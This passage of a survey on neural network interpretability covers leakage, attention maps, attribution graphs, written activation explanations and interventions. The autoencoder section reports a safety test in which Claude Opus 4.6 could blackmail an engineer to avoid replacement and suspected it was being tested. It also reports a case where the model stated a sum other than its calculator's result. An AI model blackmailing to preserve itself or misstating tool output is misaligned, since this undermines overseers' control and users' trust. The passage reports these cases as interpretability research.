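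But this comparison shows little about the 500 unlabelled numbers. Many small weights together can matter more than five large ones, and the accuracy gap of nearly 26 points suggests that the unlabelled numbers matter a great deal. A user who reads the 22 scores gets only part of the reason for the prediction.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but replies that when the list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This reply confuses describing the bird with explaining the prediction. An incomplete list gives an incomplete description of the bird whichever model uses it, but if there is no leakage, the list fully explains the model's prediction because the second stage received no other information. Someone who mainly wants the right species should prefer the leaky model, but using it means losing part of the explanation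 for why the model chose that species.

For some designs, how well a model responds to corrections is also weaker evidence than it seems. Concept embedding models represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for yes and one for no, and a correction selects one of them. The first stage computes both lists for each image, so they can hold almost anything. When researchers removed up to 90 per cent of the bird concepts from training, accuracy stayed about the same. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, the list for the correct answer carried more information about the label than the list for the wrong answer. A correction can then improve the prediction just by selecting the more informative list. This can't happen in Espinosa Zarlenga's model with 500 extra numbers, because a correction there replaces a single score with a 0 or a 1.

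Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage but grants that corrections can stop working in leaky models when the inputs differ from the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga also grants that leaked information may include misleading shortcuts, but treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. For a hospital deciding whether to use a leaky model, the shortcuts would still be a drawback of allowing leakage.

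### The whole picture in a patch of sky

Most networks have no list of concepts, but researchers still attach labels to their parts, often without saying so. In a vision transformer, the labels are places in the image. The network cuts an image into small square patches and gives each patch its own position, as a language model does with words. An extra position, here called the summary position, collects a description of the whole image. These labels suggest that the numbers at a patch's position describe that patch. If they do, an attention map would show which parts of the image the network relied on, because it shows how strongly the summary position draws on each patch.

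Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed bright spots in uninformative areas of these maps, often in plain background. In the largest version of DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, the final list of numbers at most positions had a norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) below 100, but at about 2.4 per cent of positions the norm was above 150. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. They appeared where a patch looked much like its neighbours, so the network could discard the patch's contents without losing much.

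Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the numbers at single positions to find out what information the outliers held. Outliers held less information about their own patch than ordinary positions did. A classifier correctly located an ordinary patch in the image 41.7 per cent of the time, but an outlier patch only 22.8 per cent of the time. Outliers held much more information about the whole image. From one ordinary position, a classifier identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 17.1 per cent of the time, compared with 79.1 per cent from one outlier. For cars, the figures were 10.8 and 85.2 per cent.

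These results show that the information is present and, in this case, that it moved. A patch of empty sky contains nothing about the type of aircraft, and only attention heads carry information between positions, so some heads must have moved that information to the patch. The classifiers can't show whether later layers use it.

### Registers

Darcet and colleagues suspected that the network was using background positions as scratch space, so they trained new models with a few extra positions, called registers, which correspond to no part of the image and which the network discards at the end. The outliers disappeared from the patches, and a single register was enough to clean up the attention maps. DINOv2 also became slightly better at classifying images and much better at finding objects without labels, where its score on one dataset rose from 35.3 to 55.4. Another model, OpenCLIP, got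 slightly worse at finding objects.

In large models, a clean map may not be trustworthy. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied four sizes of DINOv2 with registers, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. In the last layer, they let the summary position draw only on the patches or only on the registers, and compared the results with the normal output.

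In the two smaller models, the patches alone gave almost the normal output. In the largest, the registers alone came closer to the normal output than the patches did. Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the normal output and tested it on the output from patches alone. It did poorly for the two larger models. In one example, the largest model's attention map was clean, but the patches' contribution to the summary position, as shown in the map, had a similarity of about −0.01 to the layer's total, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

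This experiment tests whether the model uses a route by blocking it and measuring the change in the output. In the large models, registers removed the visible sign of the problem from the attention map, but information about the image still reached the output through the registers, which the map doesn't show. That information must have come from the patches, but it left them in earlier layers, so a map of the last layer can't show which patches it came from. The effect varied between images, and for some, even the largest model drew mainly on the patches.

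Measuring how similar a register is across images can miss information specific to each image. In the largest model, the register with the highest norm had an average similarity of 0.9989 between images, but a few very large values dominated that comparison. The network scales those values down before attention reads the register, and the smaller values can differ from image to image.

Lappe and Giese found that information took another route in the largest model without registers. Each layer adds its result to what is already at the summary position, and by the last layer most of the answer was there. The last attention step made only small corrections, so its map was a poor guide to the output in this model too.

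Two studies from 2026 suggest that the outliers were only part of the problem. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the original analysis on more models. They confirmed that outliers in the largest DINOv2 tend to appear in repetitive parts of the image. But in the next size down, they found bright spots in the attention map at positions with ordinary norms. They also found outliers in some small models, which the original account would not have predicted. Searching for large norms therefore won't reliably find every position the network uses for something else.

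In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found the patch whose numbers most resembled the summary of the image, and checked whether it lay inside a box drawn around the main object. The patch was inside the box for 42.7 per cent of images in a standard vision transformer, 41.5 per cent in one with registers, and 68.4 per cent in an older kind of network without attention heads. Registers removed the large norms but did not bring the image-wide information back to the object.

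Shi and colleagues also covered patches of the input image. Accuracy didn't fall when they covered more than half of the image, starting with the patches most similar to the summary, but it dropped steeply when they covered the least similar patches first. They concluded that information about the object spreads into the background as the network processes the image. The similarity shows that the information is present there, and the covering experiment shows that the network can stay accurate without the background's own pixels. Neither result shows whether the output uses what the network stores at those positions, because the network can still store information at the position of a covered patch.

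They found more direct evidence of how the information gets there by restricting attention in every layer of a small model to nearby patches. The most similar patch then fell inside the box for 59.8 per cent of images, up from 50.1, but accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. Moving information between distant positions makes the network harder to interpret but helps it recognise what is in the picture.

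### Context at commas

In a language model, the natural assumption is that the important information sits at the important words. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tested how much of the preceding text they could recover from a single position. They took the model's activations at one token from every layer and combined them into a single list of numbers. They then trained a copy of the model to reconstruct all the earlier text from that list. For token $i$, with $e_i$ for the combined list and $w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}$ for the earlier tokens, the score is

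$$C_i = -\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i)$$

A low score means the copy assigned the true text a high probability, so the position holds a lot of context. On Wikipedia passages, the lowest scores came from punctuation and function words such as "the". Nouns were among the hardest places to recover the text from. The pattern held across several sizes of three model families, OPT, Phi and Llama.

As with the patch of sky, this shows that the information is present and that it moved there. A comma itself contains almost no information about the sentence before it, so attention heads must have moved the context to its position. But a copy of a language model trained to extract this information can recover far more than the original model's later layers may ever use.

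To see whether the context matters, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted common function words or punctuation from the text they gave to four models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, removing function words lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 43.0 to 36.5 per cent, while removing punctuation lowered it only to 41.9. On a test that hides facts in up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text, the same model fell from 38.8 per cent to 33.1 without function words and to 35.9 without punctuation. Removing only the articles made no difference on this test.

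Deleting function words removes places where the model could store context, but it can also change the text's meaning and make it unlike most of what the model saw in training. Razzhigaev and colleagues tried to preserve the meaning by having GPT-4o delete only words and punctuation whose removal wouldn't alter it. Accuracy still fell in all four models on both tests. On the long-text test, two of the four did slightly worse after this careful deletion than after removing every function word and punctuation mark. That is hard to explain if the damage comes mainly from lost storage, since the careful deletion should leave more storage in place.

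The deletions therefore show that models do better with the words than without them, but not that models use the context stored there. An interchange intervention could test this more directly. The experimenter would leave the comma in the text and replace only the activations at its position with those from a comma in another passage. If the answer changed to fit the other passage, the model must have been using context stored at the comma.

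## What do feature graphs and written explanations leave out?

The feature graph that showed "Sally" leading straight to "Sally" left out a route that decided the answer, even though feature graphs look more like maps of where information goes than any other kind of explanation. Their arrows do connect features at different positions in the text, but a simplification that researchers make when they build these graphs caused the omission.

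### How to build an attribution graph

A feature graph, technically called an attribution graph, explains a single prediction on a single prompt. MLP neurons are hard to label because many of them respond to several unrelated things, so in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLPs' outputs with far more units, only a few of which are active at once. These units are the features in the graph. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which roughly a hundred are active at any one position.

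In this design, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a_k$ lists the activations of the features at layer $k$, the transcoder's imitation of the MLP output $y_\ell$ is

$$\hat y_\ell=\sum_{k\le \ell} W_{k\to \ell}\,a_k$$

The transcoder imitates the MLPs imperfectly. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted it for every MLP in an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the prompts. (This was a fairly hard test, because they chose prompts that the original model got right but not very confidently.) To explain a particular prompt, they therefore add back the transcoder's error at each layer, $e_\ell = y_\ell-\hat y_\ell$, as an error node.

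With the error nodes included, the rebuilt model gives exactly the original output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses a similar construction, notes that this holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to it. The match is also not evidence that the explanation is good, since even if a transcoder always output zero, the error nodes would supply the MLPs' entire output and the match would still be exact.

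The last step is to freeze the attention weights, along with the scaling factors that the network applies to the stream. The direct links between features are then linear, and the arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ is a constant for that prompt. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. Their usual settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduce the behaviour that the graph explains by a fifth.

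Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. The prompt contains its name followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote that word's first letter in the right position, and those lead to "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the attention heads attend, which the graph can't show.

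Error nodes are a more visible gap. They have arrows going out but none coming in, so a path traced backwards ends there. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures this with a replacement score, the fraction of the influence from prompt to answer that passes only through nodes other than error nodes. A new way of dividing active features among layers raised the score by 0.04 with the same number of features. But the score only covers paths in the graph, so a graph could reach the maximum of 1 without explaining why any attention head attended to the positions it did.

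### Where the heads look

Researchers freeze attention by running the network once, recording how strongly each head attends to each position, and treating those weights as constants. The graph keeps the output-value half of each head, so its arrows can show what information the head moved. It leaves out the query-key half, which computes the weights, because the weights are now fixed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs account for information flowing between positions, but not for why the model moved it.

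A feature graph sometimes leaves out the reason for a model's choice, even when that reason is all that needs explaining. Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked when World War II ended and has to choose between (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answers "B", and the original graph has an arrow from the "B" in the list of options to the "B" in the answer. The graph would look much the same if the model had picked B at random, so it doesn't explain why the model took the letter from that option and not from another.

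Kamath and colleagues found the reason in the query-key half of a small group of attention heads. "Correct answer" features are active on the text of option B, and these heads tend to attend to text with such features, especially when the context calls for an answer to a multiple-choice question. To test this explanation, they weakened these features on option B and added them to A or C, and the results supported it.

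In another case, even the contents of the arrows don't show why the model accepts a right colour and rejects a wrong one. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. For both questions, the features behind the answer drew on the "banana" position, mostly on generic features for nouns. Those features differed slightly between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

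The difference was in which heads moved the information. Concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and turn the information into a feature for plausible properties. Discordance heads attend when the two don't fit, and produce a feature for discordant statements. Whether yellow suits a banana therefore affects the answer by determining which heads attend.

Kamath and colleagues confirmed that this route matters by intervening on the yellow-banana prompt. They weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, but only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less, the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A graph with frozen attention predicts no effect, because it holds attention constant and the intervention directly changes nothing else. This is a leak by the definition used for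 the adder, because information reaches the output by a route that the explanation omits.

### Taking an attention score apart

Kamath and colleagues recover the missing half with a method called query-key attribution. It relies on the fact that a head's score for two positions is a product of the activations at both. Suppose the query position contains features with activations $a_i$ and directions $v_i$, and the key position contains features with activations $b_j$ and directions $u_j$. Leaving out bias and error terms, the score is

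$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\,u_j$$

Each term shows how much one pair of features contributed. If a hundred features are active at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms, and researchers read the largest first.

In a longer version of the aunt prompt, the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops after "Aunt Mary", and Haiku continues with "Sue". One large term pairs a "Mary" feature at the second "Mary" with a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue". Another pairs "name of an aunt or uncle" features at both positions. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are weak, so two largely separate matches lead the head to attend to the same place. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification, because many smaller terms also contribute.

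Knowing why a head looked somewhere is useful only if that head helped to produce the answer. The second part of the method, head loadings, divides each arrow among the heads that carried it. For an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$, head $h$ contributes

$$a_s\,a_t\;\big(v_t^\top W^{h}_{OV}\,v_s\big)\,A^{h}_{ts}$$

where $A^{h}_{ts}$ is how strongly the head draws on the source position. In the banana case, the loadings were what revealed that different heads had carried similar-looking arrows.

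The method explains attention scores, but a head uses attention weights, and each weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. If one position scores 2 and the only other position scores 1, the first gets 73 per cent of the head's attention. If the other position scores 5, the first gets 5 per cent, although its own score and every term in it are unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the competing positions by hand but have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter. They also left out the effect of word order, which may determine which of two aunts in the same text a head attends to.

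Error nodes also limited Kamath and colleagues' attempt to trace how the model worked out that 1945 was the correct answer. In the graph, the model appeared to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of World War II in the question, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions, so the researchers could trace the computation no further.

### Why routes multiply

Head loadings are hard to calculate in an ordinary attribution graph, because an arrow may span many layers. Suppose each layer has 12 heads. At every layer, information can go through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream and skip them all, which makes 13 options. Across five layers there are

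$$13^5 = 371{,}293$$

paths. This counts only the choice of heads. Information moving between two positions six tokens apart can also stop at the positions in between, and including those stops brings the number to about 61 million.

The arrow shows the total over all these paths, which is easy to compute. If one path contributes +3 and another −3, they cancel and the graph shows no arrow, even though blocking either path would change the result.

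To avoid the problem, Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to describe the stream in terms of features at every layer, so each arrow crosses only one layer and cannot contain a chain of heads. Sparse autoencoders resemble transcoders but rebuild an activation from itself instead of imitating an MLP. The resulting graph accounts for attention better, but its links through MLPs are no longer linear, so an arrow there may describe only what happens very close to the prompt under study.

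### Attention in the graphs of 2026

Researchers have since tried to include attention from the start. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents "complete replacement models", which the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built for the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. These models use transcoders for the MLPs and a second set of learned features for attention. Selecting an attention feature shows the pairs of query and key features that made it attend from one position to another.

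"Complete" here means only that both kinds of component have features, not that the features capture everything. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that each attention feature in this design can write in only one direction. Some behaviours need many directions, such as copying the token that followed the current token last time it appeared. The method splits each of these behaviours across many features, although it might make more sense to treat it as one.

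The method in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) requires no training. It passes credit backwards through the network from the answer, dividing it at each head into a query branch, a key branch and a value branch. The paper tests this on sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Alice". Earlier interventions had shown that some heads detect the repeated name and pass this information to S-inhibition heads, which change the queries of later heads so that these don't copy that name. The new method found the S-inhibition heads on the query branch in every run, typically ranking them first. They appeared on the key branch in only 48 per cent of runs, with a typical rank of tenth.

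Credit measures how much a component contributed on this run, which can differ from the effect of removing it. Components in the first layer received high credit even on prompts where no name repeated, so they seem to contribute to everything. The list of individual paths can also miss credit that is spread over many paths, because the program keeps the list manageable by dropping any path with credit below 0.001. If a total credit of 1 were spread evenly over 371,293 paths, each would carry less than 0.000003 and the list would be empty. The cutoff doesn't affect the total credit for each input token, which the method calculates without it.

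Luger and colleagues studied what individual attention heads do across a wide range of text, and found that labels based on one prompt are often too narrow. One head in Haiku, which earlier work found to measure the length of a line, also links the two pieces of a year such as 1776 to each other, and does the same for the pieces of long words. The head that picks the right option in multiple-choice questions seems to have the more general role of copying content that the model has marked as relevant.

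Another head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had used the name of a Zambian charity to write Zambian features at the position of "a", much as models store context at punctuation. The later head tends to link places that don't belong together. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. An attention map labelled with words would have made the connection look meaningless, because it leaves out the earlier step that put the Zambian features at "a".

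*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) still holds attention constant when building attribution graphs for diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over several steps. The paper states that its graphs show where information flows but not why the model attends there. Labelled features account for 84 per cent of the input to be explained for features of the text prompt and 46 per cent for features of the image, where error nodes account for another 30 per cent.

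Graphs with gaps this large can still be useful. The model tends to draw a red stop sign when asked for a white one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a "red" feature together with three others that the graph showed feeding into it. On a set of such prompts, 82.1 per cent of images then had the requested colour. When they instead chose the three other features by how often these were active alongside "red", the figure was 76.7 per cent, which is not a statistically significant difference. However, this method ruined the object in 21.7 per cent of images, compared with 13.8 per cent when they used the graph.

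### From an activation to a paragraph and back

Graphs describe routes in terms of thousands of labelled parts. A natural language autoencoder produces ordinary sentences instead, but describes only one activation at a time. With $V$ for the first model, which describes an activation $h$, and $R$ for the second, which rebuilds it from the text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to reduce the average error

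$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their systems for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and by penalising the writer for drifting too far during the main training.

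They then tested whether the readable text still contained a hidden code. If information were hidden in the order of the points or the exact wording, changing those should make the activation harder to rebuild. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow with training. Shortening the text to two or three sentences or removing contradictory claims lowered the score much more, but those changes also remove ordinary content, so they provide little evidence about a code.

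A written explanation could encode information in its choice of claims, and that code would survive paraphrase and translation. There are signs of something like this. The explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Deleting on-topic false claims like this one hurt the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. So a false detail may help the second model recover the right theme while misleading a person who takes it literally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and for claims that recur at several positions, which are more often true.

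The written themes have some connection to what the model does. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the explanation of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in that explanation, rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planned rhyme.

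The autoencoder's descriptions can also miss something that the model writes down. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer to prevent its replacement. Its responses mentioned a suspicion that it was being tested more often than the autoencoder's descriptions did. The researchers had sampled only 50 positions from responses thousands of tokens long, but the descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even at positions right next to where the model had written it.

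A description of one activation can't show how the model computed it. In another case, Opus 4.6 reported the answer to a sum as 491, although the calculator it had called returned 492. The written descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to find out how that number reached the answer. The graph showed that the model drew on both numbers, but more strongly on its own. They also warn that the descriptions are written by a large network, which might infer things the activation doesn't contain.

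### Why unexplained variance isn't missing computation

A score of 0.7 means that the text explains 70 per cent of the variance in the activations, but it may capture more or less than 70 per cent of the information the network uses. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, with variances of 9 and 1, and later layers read only the second. A description that perfectly captures only the first number explains 90 per cent of the variance but omits everything the later layers use. Everything that affects the output is in the second number, so a description could include all of it and still explain only 10 per cent of the variance.

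The same problem arises with the error nodes in a graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders with a simpler method that keeps only an MLP's most active neurons and applies a learned correction. Transcoders fell between two versions of the simpler method on unexplained variance, but substituting them changed the model's predictions substantially more than substituting any version of the simpler method. The size of an error node may therefore not reflect how much it matters to the answer. Finding out requires changing the node and measuring the effect.

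### How much can a model report?

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a case where a small share of the variance does most of the work. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for the part of an activation that a model could put into words. For each layer $\ell$, the method measures how a small change to the stream affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones, and averages the effect over a thousand prompts:

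$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

This gives every token in the model's vocabulary a direction that makes the model more likely to say it, now or later. About 25 of these directions are active at any one time, and the paper uses the term J-space for what they can express together. The J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this share as less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

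To test what the small J-space part does, the researchers split a concept's activation into that part and the rest, then swapped each separately. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently chose something, such as a sport, and then named it. In the other, it answered questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has.

| Task | Part swapped | Share of the concept's variance | Swaps that worked |
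|---|---|---|---|
| Name the chosen item | J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| Name the chosen item | The rest | about 93% | 5% |
| Answer with a middle step | J-space | 10–15% | 61% |
| Answer with a middle step | The rest | 85–90% | 28% |

A swap counted as a success in the first task if the new item reached the model's top five candidates, and in the second if the matching answer came first. Some of the effect of "the rest" came from later layers copying the concept back into the J-space. When the researchers prevented that, the 5 per cent success rate fell to zero and the 28 per cent rate fell to 6 per cent.

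So a description of the J-space could be nearly complete for these tasks despite missing most of the variance, but for other tasks it would omit information the model uses. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue them. The model broke its lines in about the right place, which requires some count of characters, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties there, the line breaks didn't move. When they asked directly for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same intervention changed the answer from 46 to 65.

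A word can also appear in the J-space without affecting how the model does the task. While the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared about equally often whatever the researchers asked it to do. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, and changed its example of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The swap had no effect when the model was asked to continue the passage, which it still did in fluent Spanish. The explanation "the model recognises Spanish and therefore writes Spanish" would sound right, and the word was present, but the information that kept the text in Spanish took another route.

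The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions that required an intermediate step, while performance on multiple-choice tests and sentiment judgements barely fell. The model depended less on the J-space when it could write out its reasoning, and its scores on school maths problems fell much less than when it had to answer directly.

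A natural language autoencoder tries to rebuild the whole activation, so these results don't limit what it can describe. It might mention a character count that the J-space lacks. The J-space method also doesn't find everything that a model could report. It has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several. Swaps of small numbers often failed when the model had to use the number for something else. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model handles such numbers outside the workspace or represents them inside it in a form that their method doesn't detect.

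## Can the tests themselves mislead?

Most of the evidence so far that a network uses some route comes from interventions. An intervention can miss a route the network uses if other parts of the network offset the change. It can also open a route the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs, and so support a wrong explanation of how the network works.

### Cutting off a head

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing an important part of a language model often had surprisingly little effect. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they measured its direct contribution, which is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred next token. They also measured the layer's importance by how far that score fell when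 they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer usually did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution. The damage should be at least as large, because later layers may also need the removed layer's output. But when the researchers removed one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so removing a layer that directly contributes 10 points may lower the score by only 3. The researchers named this effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, but it is more generally called self-repair.

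In an extreme case, one part of a network carries the number $u$ to the output, and a second part adds nothing while the first is intact but supplies $u$ itself when the first is damaged. If an experimenter sets the first part to zero, the output stays the same. The experimenter may then conclude that the first part does nothing, even though it alone supplies $u$ on ordinary inputs.

Researchers who had seen similar backups in GPT-2 suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. But McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so it can't be the whole reason. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that still work when parts fail, but they had no evidence for this.

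### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts of a model that seem to replace damaged ones during "self-repair" were already working before the damage. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the effect of a statement's truth on the answer.

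Instead of deleting the core, they varied the strength $\lambda$ of its signal. At $\lambda=1$ the core has its normal value. At $\lambda=-1$ it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at $\lambda=0$ it is halfway between. They then measured how much each later part contributed to the right answer. A backup that switches on would do nothing until the signal had fallen below some level. What they found was close to a straight line:

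$$E(\lambda)=b+\gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 later parts tested, and negative for 52 of those. A part with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the core in normal operation and opposes it less as the core's signal weakens. Lines fitted at $\lambda=1$, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9 per cent of each part's range.

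Suppose the core adds $5\lambda$ to the score and a counterweight adds $-2\lambda$. In the intact model, where $\lambda=1$, together they add 3. At $\lambda=0$ both add nothing, so the score falls by 3. That drop correctly measures how much the output would change without the signal, but it understates the core's own contribution, which is 5.

The difference also determines whether an explanation leaks. A counterweight affects ordinary answers, so an explanation that mentions only the core omits a route the network uses. An explanation of ordinary answers can safely leave out an idle backup, but a prediction of how the network behaves when damaged needs to include it.

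Ahmad and colleagues chose to test parts whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. Five points close to a line could also fit some other smooth curve. On a task about names in GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

Kamath and colleagues encountered self-repair in the Aunt Sally experiment. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from answering "Sally", they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of its attention heads. They suspected that when one head stopped attending to the name, a later one started. When they froze the attention of all the heads they weren't steering, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. So changes in the other heads' attention had been offsetting the intervention, though the experiment can't show whether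 those heads were backups or counterweights. Either way, a researcher who tested heads one at a time could wrongly dismiss many as unimportant.

### Swapping a sum

The opposite error is easiest to see in a network with three internal units, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed. It takes a number $x$ and returns the same number:

$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=0,\qquad h_3=x,\qquad \text{output}=2h_2+h_3$$

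Nothing uses $h_1$, so it is disconnected from the output. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is dormant because it is zero for every input. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output.

Researchers often swap a combination of units instead of a single unit. Here an experimenter might swap the sum $h_1+h_2$ and leave the difference $h_1-h_2$ unchanged. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the sum goes from 1 to 5 while the difference stays at 1, so $h_1=3$ and $h_2=2$.

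| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source input, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, with $h_3$ from the source | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, with $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base, with only the sum $h_1+h_2$ from the source | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last swap produces exactly the output an experimenter would expect if the sum carried $x$. But $h_3$, which actually carries $x$ to the output, still holds 1. The information came from the disconnected unit, and the swap moved some of it into the dormant unit, where it could affect the output. Swapping both units completely has no effect, because the source's value of $h_2$ is also zero.

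Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, using sentences like the earlier Alice and Bob example, which the model should complete with the name that appears only once. They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction in the activations until swapping activations along it produces the output that an explanation predicts. The direction was meant to represent the order of the two names. They measured how much a swap closed the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, with 100 per cent meaning that the scores were equal.

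Inside one MLP, a swap along the learned direction closed 46.7 per cent of the gap. Swapping all the MLP's internal activations slightly widened the gap, by 8 per cent. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the swap along it closed only 13.5 per cent. Many directions in an MLP can cause this kind of error. This one has 3,072 internal values but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its internal activations have no effect on its output.

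### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the effect is just a fact about the geometry of the network's activations, and that the test for it also classifies genuine routes as illusions.

The test removes the part of a direction that does not affect the output, then repeats the swap. If most of the swap's effect disappears, the direction is suspect. Wu and colleagues applied this test to $h_3$. Raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even $h_3$ lies partly along a direction that does not affect the output. With that part removed, the swap kept only 20 per cent of its effect, raising the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

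Removing part of a direction shortens it, and the 20 per cent figure depends on Wu and colleagues having left it short. Restoring its length would make the loss smaller, not larger as they write. At full length, the swap sets $h_2$ to 1.6 and $h_3$ to 1.8, and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5.

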